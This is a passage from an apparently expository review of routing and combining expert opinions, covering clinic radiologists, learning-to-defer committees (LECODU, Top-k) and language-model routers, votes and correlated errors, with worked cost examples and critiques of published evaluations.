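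DeSalvo and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets, with one simulated expert for each class. Each expert was always right about their own class and guessed on the others. The method achieved about the same accuracy as standard training while requesting about 35% to 40% as many answers on datasets with two classes, and less than 30% as many on datasets with more classes.

Much of that saving comes from asking at most one expert per case, rather than from choosing which cases to ask about. That limit alone halves the number of answers with two experts, and cuts it to less than 4% with 26, the most in any of the tests. The test compared the method only with asking everyone, so it doesn't show whether asking one random expert about every case would have worked as well. Experts with such clear specialities are also unusually easy to learn about.

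If the clinic bought one reading per training image, its bill would fall to 40,000 units and the router would pay for itself after 20,000 images. But this training suits routing better than combining, because only one reader sees each image, so the clinic learns nothing about how the readers' errors overlap.

### When fees are tiny or rise with the workload

If a reading costs almost nothing, any opinion that is expected to improve the decision is worth having. Errors that readers share then limit how much extra opinions can help. If readers who are each right 80% of the time all give the same answer on half the images, their vote cannot be more than 90% accurate, however many readers vote.

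Human readers have limited time, so how much an extra reading delays other images depends on how busy the readers are. Suppose each of the clinic's three readers can read 100 images in an eight-hour day, and 90 images arrive each day. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and reading times, an image's average time from joining a reader's queue to being read is one eight-hour day divided by the number of additional images the reader could read per day.

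| Design | Images per reader per day | Average time per reading, including the queue |
|---|---|---|
| One reader per image | 30 | 7 minutes |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 70 | 16 minutes |
| Three readers per image | 90 | 48 minutes |

When a clinic goes from one reading per image to three, the work triples, but each reading takes seven times as long. Each extra reading also delays the images behind it. The clinic should count that delay, along with the reader's fee, in the break-even rule, which means asking for fewer second opinions on busy days.

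If the total number of readings is fixed, the clinic can instead assign them to the cases where they are expected to help most. Kamar and colleagues tried this with a fixed total of votes across their 1,000 galaxies. Assigning each vote to the galaxy with the highest estimated value of information was more accurate than assigning votes at random, whatever the total.

### Why experts' time is often missing

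Published comparisons often count queries and treat them all as equally expensive. DeSalvo and colleagues' framework allows for fees, but they counted only right and wrong answers when training their routers and reported the cost of training as a number of queries. Sheng and colleagues gave every label the same price. This keeps the mathematics simple and makes methods easy to compare. Simulated experts also take no time to answer, and researchers who reuse old answers don't have to pay for them again.

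Researchers may leave time out of the cost of an opinion even when their data include it. Galaxy Zoo recorded how long volunteers spent on each galaxy, and Kamar and colleagues used these times to help predict the right answer, but they assigned every vote the same cost.

Counting queries can make sequential designs look more efficient than they are, because the last expert gets the disputed cases, which may take longer. If settling a disagreement takes three times as long as an ordinary reading, asking two readers, and a third only when they disagree, uses as much time on average as 2.96 ordinary readings, almost as much as a committee of three. Many of the English screening centres described earlier arbitrated in groups of two or more, which uses at least two people's time for each disputed image.

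## Can a system learn how many experts each case needs?

In the sequential designs of the previous section, the clinic sees each answer before deciding whether to ask another reader. It can also use the image alone to decide in advance how many readers to ask, as in the MASAI trial, where an AI score determined whether one radiologist or two read each image. All the readers can then work at the same time, so patients with difficult images don't have to wait longer. But the clinic has to predict which images need several readings without knowing whether its readers will disagree.

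The table shows how much the clinic could gain across its four kinds of image. It uses the competences from the earlier router example, a fee of 1 unit per reading and a penalty of 100 for a wrong label. It assumes that the readers' errors are independent and that the clinic either uses the model, asks one reader or takes a majority vote of all three.

| Kind of image | Share of images | Expected cost of the model alone | Of the best single reader | Of a vote of three | Cheapest choice |
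|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 4.0 | 11.0 | 10.2 | Model |
| Dense tissue | 20% | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.2 | Three readers |
| Tiny calcium deposits | 10% | 30.0 | 9.0 | 13.7 | B alone |
| Scars from surgery | 10% | 18.0 | 16.0 | 12.4 | Three readers |

If the clinic asks at most one reader per image, its average cost is 7.1 units per image. If it asks either no readers or all three, the average is 7.0. Choosing the number of readers case by case lowers it to 6.6. The saving is small, and the clinic gets it only if it learns the right number for each kind of image.

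### Committees that should include the best expert

Verma and colleagues use conformal prediction to select a few experts from a pool, much as it was used earlier to select a few plausible labels for a case. They assume that each case has one best expert, the one most likely to be right, and look for a committee that includes this expert with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The members then decide by majority vote. Past cases show only which experts were right, not which one was most likely to be, so the method uses the experts who were right as a stand-in for the best one.

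The simpler of their two versions ranks the experts by estimated competence. For each past case, it adds up the estimates from the top of the ranking down to the lowest-ranked expert who was right. It then finds a threshold that 90% of these sums don't exceed. For a new case, it selects experts from the top down until the sum of their estimates reaches the threshold.

Lucky guesses make this version choose committees that are too large. Suppose two of ten experts are always right about a photograph and the other eight guess among ten labels. The lowest-ranked guesser is right 10% of the time, so leaving out that expert alone means the committee includes every correct expert in only 90% of cases. If 90% is the target, the committee needs nine members, seven of whom are guessing. In simulations with guessing experts, this version did produce committees that were far too large.

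The other version includes expert $j$ if

$$s_j(x) + b\,\big(s_j(x)-\kappa\big) > 1-\tau$$

where $s_j(x)$ is the expert's estimated competence. The system sets $b$, $\kappa$ and $\tau$ from past cases, so as to limit how often it leaves out experts who would have been right. These three numbers are the same for every case and every expert, so the rule can be rearranged into a single cut-off:

$$s_j(x) > \frac{1-\tau+b\kappa}{1+b}$$

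The system asks every expert whose estimated competence is high enough. In the simulations, the committees were close to the right size, which was the number of experts who were always right.

The number of experts who pass the cut-off is different from the number of opinions a case needs. If ten experts are certain to be right, all ten pass the cut-off, although one would be enough. If all three of the clinic's readers pass the cut-off on an easy image and only B passes it on an image with calcium deposits, the easy image gets three readings and the hard one gets one. This is harmless when extra opinions are free, as Verma and colleagues assume, but wasteful when each reader charges a fee.

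They compared these conformal committees with a fixed committee of the five top-ranked experts, using CIFAR-10 photographs and ten simulated experts. When only one or two of the ten were perfect on a photograph, the conformal committees were right about 90% of the time and the fixed committee less than 80%. With three or more perfect experts, both kinds of committee did equally well, because three correct votes are a majority of five.

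The result shows that a badly chosen fixed committee size can greatly hurt performance. It doesn't show that a committee was needed, because the comparison left out the simplest alternative, asking only the top-ranked expert. A second perfect expert can't improve on the first, so a good router would have done just as well with a single query.

The guarantee also covers only who is on the committee, not whether the vote will be right. If a committee always includes a perfect reader and two members who are each independently right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 84% of the time. The guarantee holds only on average over all the cases that the classifier passes on. If one rare kind of image makes up 10% of those cases, the clinic could leave out the right specialist for every such image and still meet a 90% target.

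### Choosing how many people to ask, but not whom

Another approach is to train a network to choose the number of experts directly. *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes LECOMH, which either uses its classifier alone or merges the classifier's output with labels from one or more people. *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) adds the option of leaving the classifier out. Its system, LECODU, has 2*M* + 1 options when it can ask up to *M* people. In the clinic, it could use the model alone, the model with one to three readers, or one to three readers without the model. Unlike CL2DC, which picks a particular reader, LECODU picks only the number of readers and then draws them at random.

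One network looks at the image and gives each option a probability. A second network receives the classifier's probabilities and the labels from the people consulted, with zeros in place of anything left out, and produces the final answer. Training minimises the error of that answer plus a cost term multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The cost is the expected number of people asked:

$$\text{cost}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{M} n\,\big(g_{\text{model}+n}(x) + g_{n}(x)\big)$$

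Here $g_{\text{model}+n}$ is the probability of using the model with $n$ readers, and $g_n$ is the probability of using $n$ readers without it. Suppose that, for one image, the first network gives 60% to the model alone, 20% to the model with one reader, 10% to the model with two readers and 10% to three readers without the model. The expected number of readings is then 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes each reading more, so the system learns to use fewer.

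The next table shows LECODU's accuracy at four levels of consultation. CIFAR-10H has labels from about 51 people for each photograph, and the system could use up to three of those labels. In the two simulated tests, each person's label was wrong 20% or 50% of the time. For Chaoyang, three pathologists labelled images of colon tissue.

| Test | Model alone | One person alone | 0.2 readings per image | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
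|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 97.4% | 95.2% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, people wrong 20% of the time | 96.6% | 79.9% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, people wrong 50% of the time | 95.9% | 50.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Chaoyang | 82.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The system was evidently good at choosing when to ask. On CIFAR-10H, it cut the error rate from 2.6% to 1.2% with an average of 0.2 readings per photograph. Asking one person about a random fifth of the photographs could have removed at most a fifth of the model's errors. The system also did better than a plain majority vote of three people on every photograph, which had an error rate of 2.5% in the LECOMH experiments and needed 15 times as many readings.

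In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy changed little beyond about half an expert reading per image. They conclude that it peaks at between 0.2 and 0.4 readings, so that using more of the experts' information isn't always best, but their figures show a plateau more than a peak. On CIFAR-10H, accuracy at 1.0 readings was 0.01 percentage points below its highest value, a difference of one photograph in 10,000. On Chaoyang, it rose until 0.6 readings and then stayed level. The largest fall in the table is 0.15 points, in the first simulated test.

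LECODU's option to leave out the classifier helped when the classifier was weak and readings were scarce. On Chaoyang, where the pathologists were more accurate than the model, LECODU was 98.1% accurate at 0.2 readings per image, compared with 95.8% for LECOMH. At 1.0 readings per image, the two were equally accurate. On CIFAR-10H, where the model was more accurate than the average person, the difference at 0.2 readings was only 0.05 points.

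LECODU treats all experts as interchangeable, which its designers acknowledge is unrealistic. This assumption limits the system to 41 options when there are 20 experts. If it could choose any group of specific experts, with or without the model, it would have more than two million. The system also doesn't need to know who gave which label, which helps with privacy.

This simplicity would reduce the clinic's accuracy on images with calcium deposits, where B alone is more accurate than a majority vote of all three readers. A randomly chosen reader is right on only 79% of these images, so LECODU could learn to use all three readings instead of one. The second network can't correct this by giving B more weight, because training shuffles the readers' labels.

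### Pathologists who wrote their own answer key

The Chaoyang results look like the strongest evidence for LECODU, but they depend on how the researchers defined the right answer. In the LECOMH experiments, the true label of a test image was the majority vote of the dataset's three pathologists, the same three people the system consults. LECODU uses the same split into training and test images, so it almost certainly uses the same labels.

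Its 99.9% accuracy therefore measures how well it reproduces the pathologists' majority vote, which is easy to do by consulting the same pathologists. All three agreed on 986 of the 1,435 test images, so any one of them could have supplied the "true" label. On the rest, two agreed, so asking all three would have given the label. A plain majority vote scored 99.58% in the LECOMH experiments. It isn't clear why the score wasn't 100%, since the labels came from the same vote.

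With this answer key, the pathologists' accuracy scores, which ranged from 86% to 99%, measure how often each one agreed with the majority. A pathologist who correctly recognised a rare cancer that both colleagues missed would have been marked wrong.

Even on these terms, the committee had little advantage over a good router once readings were plentiful. At one reading per image, the router that Verma and colleagues designed was right 99.76% of the time, compared with 99.86% for LECODU, a difference of one or two images. The router probably kept up because it could choose the pathologist who nearly always matched the key. At an average of 0.4 readings per image, the router was right only 84.2% of the time, compared with 99.4% for LECODU.

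CIFAR-10H doesn't have this problem, because its true labels come from the original collection, not from the people consulted. The results on it are better evidence that the method works, though on a much easier task.

### Ranking the experts and asking the top few

In *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, Montreuil and colleagues choose both the number of experts and who they are. Their basic design, *Top-k*, ranks everyone by expected cost on the case and consults the first *k*, where *k* is the same for every case. The classifier counts as one of the *k*. The design minimises the sum of its members' individual costs:

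$$\ell_k = \sum_{j\in S_k(x)} \big(\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[m_j \neq y] + \beta_j\big)$$

Here $S_k(x)$ is the committee for case $x$, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The best committee is the set with the lowest total expected cost:

$$S_k^*(x) = \arg\min_{|S|=k}\; \sum_{j\in S}\big(\alpha_j\,P(m_j\neq y \mid x)+\beta_j\big)$$

The best committee of size *k* always consists of the *k* members with the lowest individual costs. On dense tissue, with a fee of 4, those costs are 14 units for reader A, 15 for the model and 24 each for B and C. The best committee of one is therefore A, and the best committee of two is A and the model.

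During training, each member's score gets a weight equal to the combined cost of all the others, whatever *k* is, so members with lower costs get higher scores. In the example, A's weight is 15 + 24 + 24 = 63, the model's is 62, and B and C have 53 each. Ideal training turns these into shares of 27.3%, 26.8%, 22.9% and 22.9%. The order is right, but the differences are so small that a real network could get it wrong. Flattened targets make larger pools harder for a router in much the same way.

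The training formula is the same one Mao and colleagues had proposed for choosing a single expert. Montreuil and colleagues proved that it also works for larger sets. As training approaches the ideal, the system's cost approaches that of the best committee of size *k*. The guarantee weakens as the committee grows, because the limit on the extra cost is proportional to *k*.

The adaptive design, *Top-k(x)*, keeps this ranking and trains a second network to decide how far down to go. Its loss for a committee of size *k* is

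$$\ell_{\text{size}} = d\big(S_k(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\xi\Big(\sum_{j\in S_k(x)}\beta_j\Big)$$

where $d$ is the error of the merged answer, such as a wrong majority vote, and $\xi$ is a function that never falls as the total fee rises. For each training case, the system works out this loss for every possible size. Suppose the ranking for one image is A, the model, B, C, and the image needs a recall. If A clears it and the other three recall it, a committee of one is wrong, a committee of two is tied and a committee of three is right. A committee of four is also right but costs another fee, so three is the best size. From many such cases, the second network learns which kinds of image need a larger committee.

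Montreuil and colleagues also describe *cascades* as a special case of their design. A cascade asks a cheap model first and moves on to the next only if the first isn't confident enough. The claim holds if every expert always gives the same answer to the same case, because the case then determines where the cascade stops. But Top-k(x) would have to predict that stopping point without seeing any of the answers. Human readers' answers vary, so a clinic can't tell for certain from the image whether the first two readers will disagree, but it can find out by asking them in sequence.

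### An error measure that needs the right answer

The main test of Top-k(x) used the California Housing data, which describe 20,640 small areas and the median house value in each. The system's own predictor and its five experts were all neural networks, each trained on a different but partly overlapping region of the state. The predictor had no fee, and the experts' fees ranged from 0.03 to 0.05 and totaled 0.2. The researchers measured the *root-mean-square error*, a measure of typical error size in which large errors count extra. On their own, the six networks had errors between 15.7 and 40.3.

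The table compares the two designs on this and two other tests. For CIFAR-10, the researchers simulated six experts who were each right 94% of the time on half of the classes and guessed on the rest. For photographs of house numbers, the committee was six small networks, each trained on a random fifth of the data and between 56% and 67% accurate.

| Test and how the system merged or scored the answers | Same number for every case | Number varies by case |
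|---|---|---|
| House values, plain average, same total fee | Error of 10.08 | Error of 8.53 |
| House values, closest estimate only | Error of 6.21, asking all six | Error of 6.23, asking 4.77 on average |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote, best result | 94.7% right | 95.5% right |
| House numbers, majority vote, same total fee | 70.1% right | 70.8% right |

The first row is the best evidence that adapting the number of experts to each case helps. At an average fee of 0.095 per case, letting the number vary reduced the error of the averaged estimate by about 15%. This makes sense with regional experts, because a plain average gets worse when it includes an expert with no experience of the region.

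The second row is much weaker evidence, although it seems to show that the adaptive system needs fewer experts for the same accuracy. This measure counts only the error of the estimate in each committee that is closest to the true house value. Picking out that estimate requires already knowing the true value, so no working system could achieve an error of 6.23. Adding a network to the committee also can't make the measure worse, however bad the network's estimate, so asking all six is bound to give the lowest error. The result shows that a committee of about five networks usually contained one whose estimate was nearly as close as the best of six.

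Some of the classification results have the same flaw, because a case counts as correct if anyone on the committee gives the right label. The majority votes in the table are fairer tests, and the adaptive design gained less than one percentage point on them. The house-number test is probably more realistic than the CIFAR-10 test, because its experts were trained models, whose errors can overlap, while the CIFAR-10 experts were simulated from a list of classes.

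### What adding up individual costs leaves out

The ranking behind Top-k and Top-k(x) does not account for whether experts make the same mistakes. This does no harm if all experts charge the same fee and their errors are independent, because replacing a less accurate member with a more accurate one can only improve a majority vote.

Suppose the clinic has five readers for some kind of image. Three are right 90% of the time but always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained under the same teacher. The other two are right 85% of the time, and each errs independently of all the others. Each reading costs 1 unit and a wrong label costs 100.

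| Committee | Sum of individual costs | Accuracy of the vote | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 90% reader | 11 | 90% | 11 |
| Three 90% readers with identical errors | 33 | 90% | 13 |
| One 90% reader and two independent 85% readers | 43 | 95.2% | 7.8 |

With *k* set to three, minimizing the summed objective selects the three identical readers, whose total is 33 units, over the mixed committee, whose total is 43. Yet the mixed committee would make fewer than half as many mistakes for the same fees.

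Top-k(x) can repair only part of this. Its second loss does use the error of the merged answer, so training can reduce the committee to one reader, since the second and third identical readers add nothing. That lowers the cost from 13 units to 11. But the system can only choose how many experts to take from the top of the ranking, where the three identical readers come first. In a committee of four or five, those three always outvote the others, so every size from one to five is right 90% of the time. The system can never assemble the mixed committee that costs 7.8 units.

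Conformal committees have a similar weakness. A cut-off between 85% and 90% would admit the three identical readers and exclude the two independent ones. LECODU doesn't distinguish between the readers, so if it used three of the five, it would get the mixed committee of one 90% reader and both independent ones only by chance. Three of the ten possible groups of three have that makeup.

The training data often already contains the missing information. Top-k and Top-k(x) both need every expert's answer to every training case, so the clinic could count how often each pair or trio is wrong together. Those counts are hard to use because 20 experts can form 1,140 committees of three or 15,504 of five, and the best committee can differ from case to case. An objective with one term per expert avoids searching through all those committees.

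A simpler search would start with the best reader and keep adding whoever most reduces the error of the group's vote. In the example, this fails at the first step, because a second reader doesn't help without a third. The clinic would have to consider adding readers two at a time. After it picks one of the 90% readers, four readers remain, which makes six possible pairs, and the best pair is the two independent readers.

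## Do language models gain more from routing or from combining?

Learning how experts' errors overlap requires many cases that every expert has answered, and language models supply those answers far more cheaply than human readers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered about 390,000 answers from 33 models for *LLMRouterBench*, a comparison of routers, using $2,772 in fees and about 1,000 hours of processor time.

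Language models also differ far more in price than the clinic's readers do. Providers charge by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) lists prices recorded in August 2026, which ranged from $0.28 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash to $50 for Claude Fable 5. Switching to a cheaper model can therefore save much more than leaving out a second opinion. A system can also ask one model the same question several times and get different answers, so a committee can consist of a single model. Because the answers are free text, two correct ones may share few words, which makes votes hard to count.

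### Picking a model, counting answers or writing a new one

A model router reads the question and picks one model to answer it. The simplest kind finds the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. Urso, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference*, describe a router called PISA, which groups past questions by meaning and estimates each model's competence from how closely a new question matches each group. It then picks the model with the highest value of

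$$J_m = \alpha\,\hat p_m + (1-\alpha)(1-\bar c_m)$$

Here $\hat p_m$ is the model's estimated competence on the question, $\bar c_m$ is its average price as a share of the most expensive model's, and $\alpha$ is now the weight on accuracy, between 0 and 1. Suppose the most expensive model is right 90% of the time, and another is right 80% of the time at 5% of the price. The cheaper model scores higher when $\alpha$ is 0.8 (0.83 to 0.72), but the expensive one scores higher when $\alpha$ is 0.95 (0.86 to 0.81). Users can change $\alpha$ without retraining the router.

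A vote takes the most frequent final answer from several models or from repeated attempts by one. When many answers are possible, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. But attempts by one model tend to repeat its mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses the earlier rule for effective numbers of voters to calculate that at an error correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent ones. For answers of equal length, one from Claude Fable 5 costs as much as about 178 from DeepSeek V4 Flash, but at that correlation the 178 would be worth only 3.3 independent answers. The study also tried giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, but this didn't solve the problem.

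In the third design, several models write drafts and another model, the *aggregator*, reads them all and writes the final answer. This works for essays as well as arithmetic. The aggregator can combine the good parts of different drafts, and can even be right when every draft is wrong, but it can also introduce errors into a correct draft. The design uses compute to write the drafts, to read them and to write the final answer.

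Early systems tried all these ideas. LLM-Blender (2023) compared drafts in pairs and fused the best ones. FrugalGPT cascaded from small models to large ones. RouteLLM (2024) used human preference data to choose between a strong model and a weak one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) used six open models and several rounds of drafting. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one by GPT-4, the system won 65.1% of comparisons after a correction for length. One of its members, WizardLM, won 51.3% on its own.

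### Comparisons on the same budget

Few studies hold cost equal when they compare routing with combining. Urso and colleagues come closest. They extended PISA to committees and tested it with both fixed and varying numbers of models per question. In both versions, the system chose which models to query and then kept the answer closest in meaning to the others, giving more weight to models it predicted would be right. The researchers varied $\alpha$ to plot a curve of accuracy against cost for each design. The scores below measure the area between that curve and the accuracy of a random router, up to a cost limit, so a higher score means more accuracy for the money across a range of budgets.

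| Models asked per question | Kinds of task seen in training | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 38.3 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 37.2 | 23.5 |
| 7 | 35.2 | 22.6 |
| 11 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| Varies, up to 11 | 39.4 | 26.3 |

On average, asking one well-chosen model beat every committee of fixed size. Letting the number of models vary helped very little on familiar tasks and more on new ones, perhaps because the router's choice of model is less certain on new tasks. These averages cover four collections of questions, and the best design differed between them. Of the eight comparisons, a committee of varying size did best in four, a single model in three and a committee of five in one.

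Combining can still be worthwhile when accuracy matters more than money. On familiar tasks, the adaptive system's cheapest setting used an average of 1.3 models per question, cost $1.30 per 1,000 questions, and was 70.8% accurate. Spending $12.20 per 1,000 questions raised accuracy to 74.9%, at about 26 cents for each additional right answer. Spending $28 raised it only to 75.3%, at about $4.40 for each additional right answer. By the break-even rule, the increase from $12.20 to $28 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs more than about $4.40.

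Votes that ignore what each model is good at have done worse. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked 12 models 3,076 medical questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct.

| Test | Best single model | Majority vote | Cost of the vote |
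|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 12 models | 88.3% | 88.0% | 10.2 times as much |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% | 15 answers per question |
| Judging answers, best trio from the top five models | 89.55% | 89.61% | 3 answers per question |

A smaller committee did better on the medical questions. The best committee of four beat the best single model by 1.1 percentage points, at 3.1 times the cost. But the researchers found that committee by trying every possible one on the same questions they used to score it, so a committee chosen in advance would probably gain less.

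### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Mixture-of-Agents assumes that drafts should come from different models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested that assumption by taking all six drafts from the best model, WizardLM. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the merged WizardLM drafts won 65.7% of comparisons, while merging one draft from each of six models with the same aggregator won 59.1%. Both designs used the same number of calls, but their costs may have differed because the six models differ in size. The weakest models probably lowered the mixture's win rate, since WizardLM alone won 53.1% of comparisons in this test and the weakest of the six won only 25.4%.

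Another of their tests used three small models, one specialising in general knowledge, one in programming and one in mathematics. The averages below show how much of the gain came from routing and how much from merging.

| Who answers | Calls per question | General knowledge | Programs | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programming model, for everything | 1 | 60.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
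| The specialist for each task | 1 | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% | 61.7% |
| The best of 13 mixtures of the three models | 7 | 65.8% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| Six drafts from the specialist, merged by the general model | 7 | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% | 62.7% |

Sending each question to the right specialist raised average accuracy by 7 points and beat every mixture while making one-seventh as many model calls. Merging six of the specialist's drafts added only one point, and slightly lowered the score in mathematics, where the aggregator was weaker than the model whose drafts it merged. But choosing the specialist requires knowing what kind of task each question is. When all six drafts came from the programming model, the best of the three overall, average accuracy was 59.7%, slightly below the best mixture.

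Across more than 70 sets of drafts, average quality affected the result more than diversity did. In the programming test, an increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a 4.5-point rise in accuracy, compared with 1.4 points for the same increase in diversity. Combining different models can still help if they are about equally good. After merging 30 drafts from one model, adding a second model of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5.

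Those models date from 2024, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that a diverse committee beat repeated drafts from one model when the two were matched for quality. Mixing models therefore seems to help when several strong models of similar quality make different mistakes.

### Different models, same mistakes

That last condition is hard to meet. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company, with the same design or of similar size shared more errors. More accurate models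 also shared more errors, even after allowing for those similarities. Choosing the most accurate models to combine therefore tends to increase the overlap in their errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used a version of Cohen's kappa that counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and that takes into account the probability each model gives every option. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on one option. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, this kappa is 0.42. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that kappa rose with capability.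 Shared errors were still common in October 2026. In the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) applies Shapley and Grofman's idea of one vote per group to families of related models. This helps when some families are much larger than others and each family is usually right, but it can't remove mistakes that different families share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models to fit a model of such shared errors. In that model, some error remains however large the committee grows. Accounting for shared errors when choosing committee members has had mixed results. Urso and colleagues' system assumes errors are independent, and replacing that assumption with estimated correlations changed its accuracy from 75.3% to 75.2% on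 familiar tasks and from 63.2% to 62.4% on new ones. Using estimated correlations did help with some other ways of merging the answers.

Shared mistakes also make agreement between models a misleading sign that an answer is right. If three models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, a unanimous answer is right 99.8% of the time. But if 15% of the questions contain a trap that leads all three to the same wrong option, and each model is independently right on 94% of the rest, each model's overall accuracy is still 80%, while a unanimous answer is right only 83% of the time. A system that asks two models, and a third only if they disagree, would get every trap question wrong because the first two would agree.

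Using another model as a judge doesn't avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because judges accept wrong answers that match their own mistakes. In one of Goel and colleagues' comparisons, a Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

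### Why trained routers fall short of a perfect one

Researchers often compare routers with a *perfect router*, which picks a model that answered correctly whenever there is one. Nobody can build one, because that would require knowing the right answers, but it shows how accurate routing within a pool of models could be. In Urso and colleagues' tests on familiar tasks, a perfect router would have been 91.8% accurate at $7.33 per 1,000 questions. Their most accurate committees reached 75.3% at almost four times that cost.

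Chen points out that a router, a vote or a cascade can't be right when every model is wrong. If $\beta$ is the share of questions that all the models miss and $a_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of the best one, then

$$\text{largest possible gain} = (1-\beta) - a_{\text{best}}$$

On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the best of 15 models scored 85.0% and all 15 missed 3.0%, so a system that chooses among their answers could gain at most 12 points. A developer can measure this limit before building a router, but can't calculate it from the correlations between pairs of models alone. In a test of 67 models on mathematics problems, 5.2% of the problems were missed by every model, whereas the correlations implied about 2%.

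Trained routers capture only a small part of the possible gain. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five collections of questions, and the best router on each scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect one. Simply looking up similar past questions ranked in the top two on every collection. Chen trained several routers on an easier set of questions. The best router scored 90.6% and the best single model 90.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When he gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it chose the best overall model every time.

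Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. That works for easy questions, but the few models that answer a hard question correctly are often not the strongest overall. Questions that only a small minority of models answered correctly made up 9% to 43% of each collection, yet accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and a perfect router. Training eight routers more thoroughly, with larger networks and about 13 times as many questions, improved them by an average of only 1.2 points and left them about 13 points below the perfect router.

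Some of the gap is luck. If ten models guess independently on a four-option question, at least one is right 94% of the time, so a perfect router would score 94% even though every model is guessing. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for this bias, which comes from choosing the best model after seeing the results. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, studied five versions of one model that differed only in the random choices made during training. Chance variation reproduced 9.6 points of an apparent 11.3-point gap. Luck matters less when the models really differ. When Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers from each of nine models and counted a model as right only if most of its answers were, the perfect router's accuracy fell just one point, from 82.7% to 81.7%.

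The rest of the gap is hard to close because a router may not be able to predict from the question which model will succeed. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) distinguishes between whether the pool contains a right answer and whether a router can find it. Lu and colleagues suggest letting models begin their answers before the router chooses, which would give it more evidence but require more computation.

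A simple table may achieve much of what routers do. Lee tested 14 models on 294 questions of seven types in three languages, and counted a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in two separate runs. A fixed table that assigned one model to each combination of type and language gave 262 right answers for $3.33 per run, compared with 245 for $7.69 from the best single model. Lee chose the assignments using the same questions, so the result probably overstates the gain, and a working system would also have to recognise each question's type. Learned routers can save money too. In the *LLMRouterBench* tests, Li and colleagues found that the best router could match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, or exceed it by about 4% in relative terms. OpenRouter, a commercial router, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, though it used a different pool of models.

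### Tasks with answers that a program can check

A router's difficulties matter less if the system can check whether an answer is right, for example by running tests on a piece of code. If a model solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and the tests can identify it. A vote might miss it, because several wrong attempts could give the same answer.

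Checking also makes it safe to start with a cheap model. Suppose one model costs 1 cent and is right 70% of the time, while another costs 20 cents and is right 90% of the time. If the tests are reliable, the system can ask the cheap model first and the expensive one only after a failure. This costs an average of 7 cents and is right at least 90% of the time. A system that tries each model in turn until an answer passes is as accurate as a perfect router, without having to predict which model will be right. It costs more than a perfect router, and it returns wrong answers if the tests accept them.

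Many mathematics problems have a final number, so a program can take a vote by comparing answers even when it can't verify them. For an essay or a piece of advice, no two answers may match. The system then has to select by similarity, ask a judge or use an aggregator, and each of these can favour a mistake that several models share. The choice of selection method can also affect accuracy. When Urso and colleagues used a separate model to rank the answers instead of comparing their meanings, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 68.0% on familiar tasks and from 63.2% to 48.7% on new ones, even though they chose the committees by the same method.

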